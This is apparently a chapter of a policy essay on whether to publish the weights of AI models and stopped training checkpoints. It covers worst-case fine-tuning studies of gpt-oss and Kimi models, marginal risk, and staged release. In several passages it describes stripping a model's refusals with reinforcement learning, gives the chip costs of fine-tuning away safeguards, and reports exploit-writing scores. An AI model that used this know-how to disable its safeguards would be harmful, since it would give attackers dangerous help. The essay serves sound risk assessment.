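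Post-training compute would be harder to count than pretraining compute. In reinforcement learning, much of the compute is spent having the model attempt tasks, which from outside looks the same as a model answering customers. Someone could also generate a million worked answers with one model and then need only a small fine-tune of another, much as DeepSeek did when it fine-tuned Qwen models on R1's answers. A post-training limit should therefore include the compute used for the attempts, the grading and any training examples generated for the purpose. It should also add up all the post-training that a model and its modified copies have received, whoever did it. Otherwise, an owner could finish training a stopped checkpoint in ten permitted runs of 10²³ FLOP each.

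## Deciding whether to publish the weights

Secure storage and limits on training depend on knowing who holds the weights. Once a developer publishes the weights, anyone can download them and continue the training, including with methods invented after the release.

The Chinese company Moonshot AI showed how much a model can change with further training. In July 2026 it announced Kimi K3, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion weights. K3 solved 33.3% of the tasks on Moonshot's own test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. In October the company introduced K3.1 Pro, which Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes as K3 with much more post-training. One version of the retrained model solved 90.5% of the tasks, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026). Most people who download K3 lack the staff and practice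 tasks that Moonshot had, but they are allowed to try the same thing, because K3's licence permits modification and redistribution, according to TechInformed.

A company that serves a model from its own computers can correct a mistake. Casper and colleagues give the example of an update to GPT-4o, which OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 after outsiders found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI could not have withdrawn its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in the same way, since people were downloading it more than 3 million times a month.

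Before deciding whether to publish the weights, a developer should estimate what it would cost someone else to train the checkpoint to the dangerous capability. It should also fine-tune a copy to see how dangerous the model can become, compare the result with models already public, and allow for later methods that could take the model further.

### The completion cost when anyone can try

Only one person has to pay to complete a published checkpoint, because that person can upload the finished model for everyone else to download free. When deciding whether to publish, the developer should therefore use the lowest completion cost that any capable and willing person would face, even if most downloaders could never do the work.

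The developer should not count the model's refusals as protection when making the estimate. Casper and colleagues report that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models to disable their safeguards, and some specifically for malicious tasks. The developer also should not assume that outsiders lack the skill to make larger changes. Fortune (2026) reports that the programming company Cursor used a Kimi model to help build its own coding agent.

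Some people, such as hobbyists, can't afford to fine-tune a very large model, though a well-funded criminal group could. Full fine-tuning of a model with 2.8 trillion weights requires the memory of at least 490 chips with 80 GB each, which would cost about $29,000 a day at the earlier illustrative price. Low-rank fine-tuning needs little more memory than the weights themselves, so about 70 chips and $4,200 a day might be enough. For a model with 120 billion weights, low-rank fine-tuning might need only three chips and $180 a day, which a hobbyist could afford.

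### OpenAI's worst-case fine-tuning of gpt-oss

Before releasing gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, OpenAI tried to make it as dangerous as possible in two fields (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, 2025). OpenAI imagined an attacker who had expert staff, good reinforcement learning software and a computing budget of at least $1 million, but who could not train such a model from scratch. At the illustrative price, $1 million buys about four times as many chip-hours as DeepSeek used for R1-Zero.

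The researchers started from a checkpoint close to the final model and first removed its refusals, using reinforcement learning that rewarded it for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly zero, and scores on general tests did not drop.

For biology, OpenAI trained gpt-oss to search the web while reasoning. The training material included public biology and chemistry questions, OpenAI's own collections, and laboratory protocols into which OpenAI's o3 model had inserted errors for gpt-oss to find. OpenAI added the errors because gpt-oss lagged furthest behind human experts at finding them.

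They compared the result with three open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, and with a version of o3 that did not refuse. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below its High threshold, which a model reaches in biology if it can meaningfully help novices create known threats.

| Biology test | Expert score | Tuned gpt-oss against the open models | Against o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers about creating biological threats | about 20% | No clear difference | Lower |
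| Multiple-choice questions on practical know-how | 80% | About equal to Kimi K2 | One point higher |
| Finding errors in published protocols | 54% | Slightly above DeepSeek | Lower |
| Troubleshooting 52 protocols that are not online | Set by 12 experts | Clearly higher | Lower |

The tuned model beat the experts on the long answers but was still worse than them at finding errors in protocols. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risk, ran four more tests. On average, the tuned model did about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek's model with web search. Having several copies answer each question and taking the most common answer did not help further.

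For cybersecurity, Wallace and colleagues trained the model on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, puzzles in which the solver breaks into a practice system to find a hidden piece of text. They blocked websites that gave away the solutions and kept the professional-level challenges for the final test. Training raised the model's score on that test only slightly, within the margin of error, and the score remained below o3's. In five simulated networks that required a chain of steps, every model scored zero unless it received hints.

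Other methods added no more than four points. These included training on another model's successful solutions and having the model choose among several possible next steps. Repeated attempts worked, but slowly. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional set. An attacker searching open-source code on a private machine could make that many attempts, but someone trying to stay hidden on a live network probably couldn't.

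The model failed mostly because it misjudged time limits, mishandled its tools or gave up on good approaches too early, problems that have little to do with hacking. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that the tuned model did not reach High in either field, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). OpenAI also found that, on most of the biology tests, some other open-weight model already scored as well as gpt-oss or nearly as well, and it published the weights.

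### How far the gpt-oss result reaches

This is a much better basis for a release than testing whether the model refuses. METR, SecureBio and others commented on the work, but Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that it might have understated the danger in several ways. Their training sets were small and contained no attacks on previously unknown flaws in real software. Their tools were basic, and more elaborate systems that divide an attack among several agents have done better in other studies. They also did not try further pretraining on the dangerous biology documents that OpenAI had filtered out.

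Wallace and colleagues may underestimate how much an attacker could gain by pretraining gpt-oss on more biology. They suggest that the gain might be small because OpenAI cut several biology datasets by only about half, and the model then did as well on biology as its general ability would predict. But half the data may have been enough to teach it most of what the tests covered. We also can't infer much from this result about the effect of the documents that OpenAI removed completely. Far stricter filtering did remove most of the measured biology knowledge from the models in *Deep Ignorance*.

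The choice of o3 as the comparison also matters, because OpenAI was already treating ChatGPT Agent, another model from that summer, as High in biology. A tuned model that roughly matches o3 is below the High threshold by an unknown amount. The test scores don't measure this gap, because OpenAI defines the threshold by how much real help a novice would get.

The biggest difficulty in applying OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss to a stopped checkpoint is that gpt-oss was a finished model. It had already had extensive reinforcement learning, and Wallace and colleagues expected only targeted improvements from more. A checkpoint halted at the end of pretraining has had none. Reinforcement learning accounted for most of R1-Zero's mathematics score, and K3's hacking score nearly tripled with more of it. A worst-case test on a stopped checkpoint should therefore include all the missing later training,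 followed by the specialised tuning that OpenAI used. That could cost millions of dollars for a large model, but this is still a small share of what the model cost to train, so a developer unwilling to pay for the test has a poor case for publishing the weights.

### Removing hacking material from Kimi K3.1 Pro

*Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) gives the fullest account of how Moonshot tried to lower its model's hacking ability before release. The company noticed that this ability rose steadily as it scaled up post-training. It traced the rise to security content in its general mid-training data and to security tasks in its reinforcement learning. For the open release, it removed both and kept the ordinary programming tasks.

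Moonshot then tested the model on recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel, with the usual defences switched on. The model received the source code, the program and a short hint, and had three attempts at each task to make the program run code of the attacker's choice. The version trained without the removal solved 90.5% of the tasks, and the released version solved 81%.

Those numbers are less precise than they look. Constantin reports that the rival open model DeepSeek V4.1-Flash scored 85.7%. All four scores, including K3's 33.3%, match 19, 17, 18 and 7 successes on a test of 21 tasks. The test may have had a multiple of 21 tasks, but if it had 21, the model solved only two fewer with the data removed, which could easily be chance.

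Taking the scores at face value, the removal undid only about a sixth of the improvement over K3. More attempts might undo the rest. If every task were equally hard and attempts were independent, a model that solves 81% in three attempts would succeed on a single attempt with probability

p = 1 − (1 − 0.81)^(1/3) ≈ 43%.

Five attempts would then solve about 94% of the tasks, more than the unrestricted version solved in three. Real tasks differ in difficulty, and the released model may never solve some of them, so five is an optimistic estimate. But a person running the model on their own chips can make as many attempts as they can pay for.

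Writing an attack on a known flaw evidently draws heavily on general skills, such as understanding unfamiliar code, using a debugger and persisting through failures. Moonshot couldn't remove those skills without spoiling the product. It also started from K3, which had already finished pretraining, so removing specialised material afterwards could not affect what K3 had learned in pretraining. Moonshot's result suggests that removing this material late in training does little to limit hacking. Removing it from pretraining as well might do more, though the model would still learn much of what an attacker needs from ordinary code.

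The comparison Maier describes measures the released model as it stands. A worst-case test would also involve fine-tuning that model on public security challenges and measuring how quickly it regained the missing points. Moonshot AI promised the full weights by November 4, which would let anyone with enough chips try this. It is unclear whether anybody has tried, and a criminal group that succeeded would have no reason to announce it.

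Moonshot deserves credit for publishing the figures with and without the removal, which few developers do. I would treat the figures as evidence against relying on this kind of removal for a checkpoint close to a hacking threshold.

### Marginal risk and the rising baseline

Developers who publish weights often argue that the release has little marginal risk, meaning that it adds little to the harm people can already do. If an equally capable model is already public, withholding another protects nobody and deprives researchers and businesses of something useful. This is a good argument when the two models really are equivalent.

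To establish that, the developer should fine-tune the rival models as hard as its own, not just compare scores, because an attacker could start from any of them. Wallace and colleagues lacked the capacity to do this and noted that they had therefore underestimated the rivals' worst case. The underestimate made gpt-oss look like a bigger step than it may have been, which is a safer error than making it look smaller. Running costs also matter, because a model that matches K3 but runs on three chips instead of 70 would make the same ability available to many more people.

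The main objection is that every release raises the baseline for the next. Suppose each developer may publish a model up to 3 points better than the best public one. After ten releases, the best public model could be up to 30 points better, though no single release looked important. Wallace and colleagues warn of this themselves and recommend considering absolute risk alongside marginal risk, so that a series of small steps does not reach the High or Critical level unnoticed.

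The answer can change quickly. By Moonshot's figures, K3.1 Pro raised the score by 48 points compared with K3 in July but added nothing compared with DeepSeek's model in October. This means a developer can make almost any release look harmless by waiting for a competitor to release a model first.

Moonshot compares its open models with closed ones. According to Maier, it does not want open weights to extend the limits of hacking ability, and it says K3.1 Pro remains behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. This rule does restrain Moonshot, but it doesn't permanently rule out releasing any capability. If a closed model became able to attack hospitals on its own, the rule would permit an open equivalent three months later. The open model would also be riskier, because a company running a closed model can monitor its users and cut them off.

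Independent tests of K3 support the claim that open models trail closed ones. In joint British and American tests reported by NIST, the American standards agency, K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated network attack, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American models. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. But the gap is narrowing. The Decoder reports that Britain's AI Security Institute put it at four to seven months, down from six to ten at the start of 2025, and warned of "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse". At the end of 2025, according to Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, no publicly evaluated model had scored above zero on one hacking benchmark; K3 was already following the path of the closed models released after that.

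A better rule would combine the marginal comparison with a fixed ceiling, above which a developer would not publish even if others already had. It would compare each release with the public models of a year earlier as well as today's, to detect when small steps in quick succession add up to a large one.

### Allowing for later methods

A developer can retest a stored checkpoint and improve its protection. If it publishes the weights, it has to allow for all future progress at the time of release. The period it has to consider has no natural end date, since the file may circulate for decades. But the extra danger fades over time, because an attacker could eventually train an equivalent model from scratch.

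Suppose training an equivalent model would cost $50 million today, finishing the published checkpoint would cost $10 million, and a criminal group has $1 million to spend. If chips and methods together make training four times cheaper each year, the group could finish the checkpoint after

log 10 / log 4 ≈ 1.7 years,

but could not train its own model until

log 50 / log 4 ≈ 2.8 years.

Publication would give the group the dangerous ability about 14 months early. If finishing the checkpoint cost only $500,000, the group could do it at once, and the head start would be the full 2.8 years. These figures are illustrative, and a single new method could suddenly change them, but they show why a low score on release day is not enough to justify publication. The developer also has to decide how long a head start it is willing to give, and to whom.

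### The decision

Casper and colleagues point out that open weights allow wider research and keep control of AI from concentrating in a few companies. Outsiders can examine a model's internal workings, which a paid online service rarely permits, and the release of DeepSeek-R1 let independent researchers study safety on a model near the frontier. Moonshot argues that open models also help defenders, such as teams checking old software that seldom gets a security review. Anyone who thinks a few companies or governments are likely to abuse powerful AI has another reason to want the weights widely available.

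The case for withholding the weights is strongest when attackers can act faster than defenders. Defenders have to find and test a fix, then install it on every vulnerable machine, while an attacker needs only one machine that is still exposed. The imbalance is worse in biology, because nobody can patch the human body the way they patch software. Delaying publication by months is valuable if defenders use the time, and the developer can always publish later.

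I think the case for publishing weights is much stronger than the case against it when a model is far below any danger threshold, but a stopped checkpoint is one of the worst candidates for publication. Its developer halted the run because the next stretch of training looked dangerous, and an unfinished model is less useful to ordinary users than a finished one of similar size. In most cases the developer could serve them better with a smaller, fully trained model.

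A developer who still wants to publish should require that the strongest tuned copy stay below the capability threshold, by a margin that covers the chosen period of later progress, and that the release stay under the fixed ceiling. If either condition fails but an equally dangerous model is already in public use, the developer has reason to reconsider how much good withholding does. The existence of such a model doesn't justify skipping the tests.

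The developer can also release the model in stages, an approach Casper and colleagues recommend studying further. It might first offer the model through its own service, then give the weights to selected testers, and finally publish them. Moonshot put K3.1 Pro online first and planned to publish the weights within 12 days. That is enough time to find obvious problems, but outsiders could not do a worst-case fine-tune without the weights, and even with them, 12 days would be far too short for a model that size.

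Governments may make part of this decision for developers. InternetUA's *Щоб не озброїти хакерів* (2026), citing Reuters, reports that in October China proposed export controls on AI technology for generating malicious software, with restrictions on tools that find flaws automatically. It is unclear how such rules would apply to a general open-weight model like K3.1 Pro, which can write attacks but is not a hacking tool.

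### Publishing every checkpoint

Some research projects publish checkpoints from throughout training as well as the final weights. The best known are Pythia, from the research group EleutherAI, and OLMo, from the Allen Institute for AI. Both also publish their training data and code, so someone who wants to finish training a checkpoint needs less skill and has less data to collect.

Much of what we know about stopped checkpoints comes from these projects. Pythia provides 154 checkpoints for each run: the starting weights, ten from the first 512 steps, and one every 1,000 steps after that. With these, Baherwani and colleagues could find when a skill appeared by testing the middle checkpoint, discarding the half of the run that couldn't contain the change, and repeating. This takes about eight tests instead of 154. With only the final weights, they would have seen that some models had the skill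 and others didn't, but not that when it appeared varies at random.

Pythia poses negligible danger. Its largest model has 12 billion weights and was trained on about 300 billion tokens, so repeating the entire run would take about 2.2 × 10²² FLOP, or under $40,000 at the illustrative price. Retraining the 32-billion-weight OLMo model that Wen and colleagues studied, up to the last checkpoint they fine-tuned, would cost about $1.6 million. Someone with that much to spend could start from a more capable open model.

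When a project publishes its final weights, also publishing earlier checkpoints usually adds little risk, because the final model is normally the best starting point for an attacker. But if the developers used unlearning to remove a dangerous ability, any checkpoint from before that step still has it. Checkpoints from before the cooldown may also be easier to fine-tune, as they were in some of the experiments described earlier. A worst-case test should cover both kinds of checkpoint as well as the final model.

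A project should no longer publish every checkpoint once its finished model, after worst-case tuning, comes within the safety margin of a capability threshold. The project has to test the model to find out whether it has reached that point, because no fixed number of weights or FLOP can replace those tests. It then has to choose the last checkpoint it can safely publish, which may be much earlier than it expects.

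Suppose a run costs $100 million and the model crosses the threshold 80% of the way through. An attacker with $10 million could pay for a tenth of the run, enough to reach the threshold from any checkpoint after the 70% mark. If training becomes four times cheaper in a year, the same money will pay for 40% of the run, and the attacker could start from the 40% mark. After two years at that rate, it will pay for all the training up to the threshold, and withholding the checkpoints will no longer stop this attacker. Even after one year, the attacker might succeed from a checkpoint before the 40% mark, because well-chosen fine-tuning could cost less than the missing pretraining.

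Research would lose something if the largest model's later checkpoints were withheld, but a project could keep most of the value by publishing the complete series of checkpoints for its smaller models and letting outside researchers work on the withheld ones inside an isolated network. Experiments on how skills form often need many runs with different seeds, which few projects can afford at the largest size. Researchers cannot use small models to see how a dangerous ability forms at the frontier, but the checkpoints they would need for that are the ones that should stay private.
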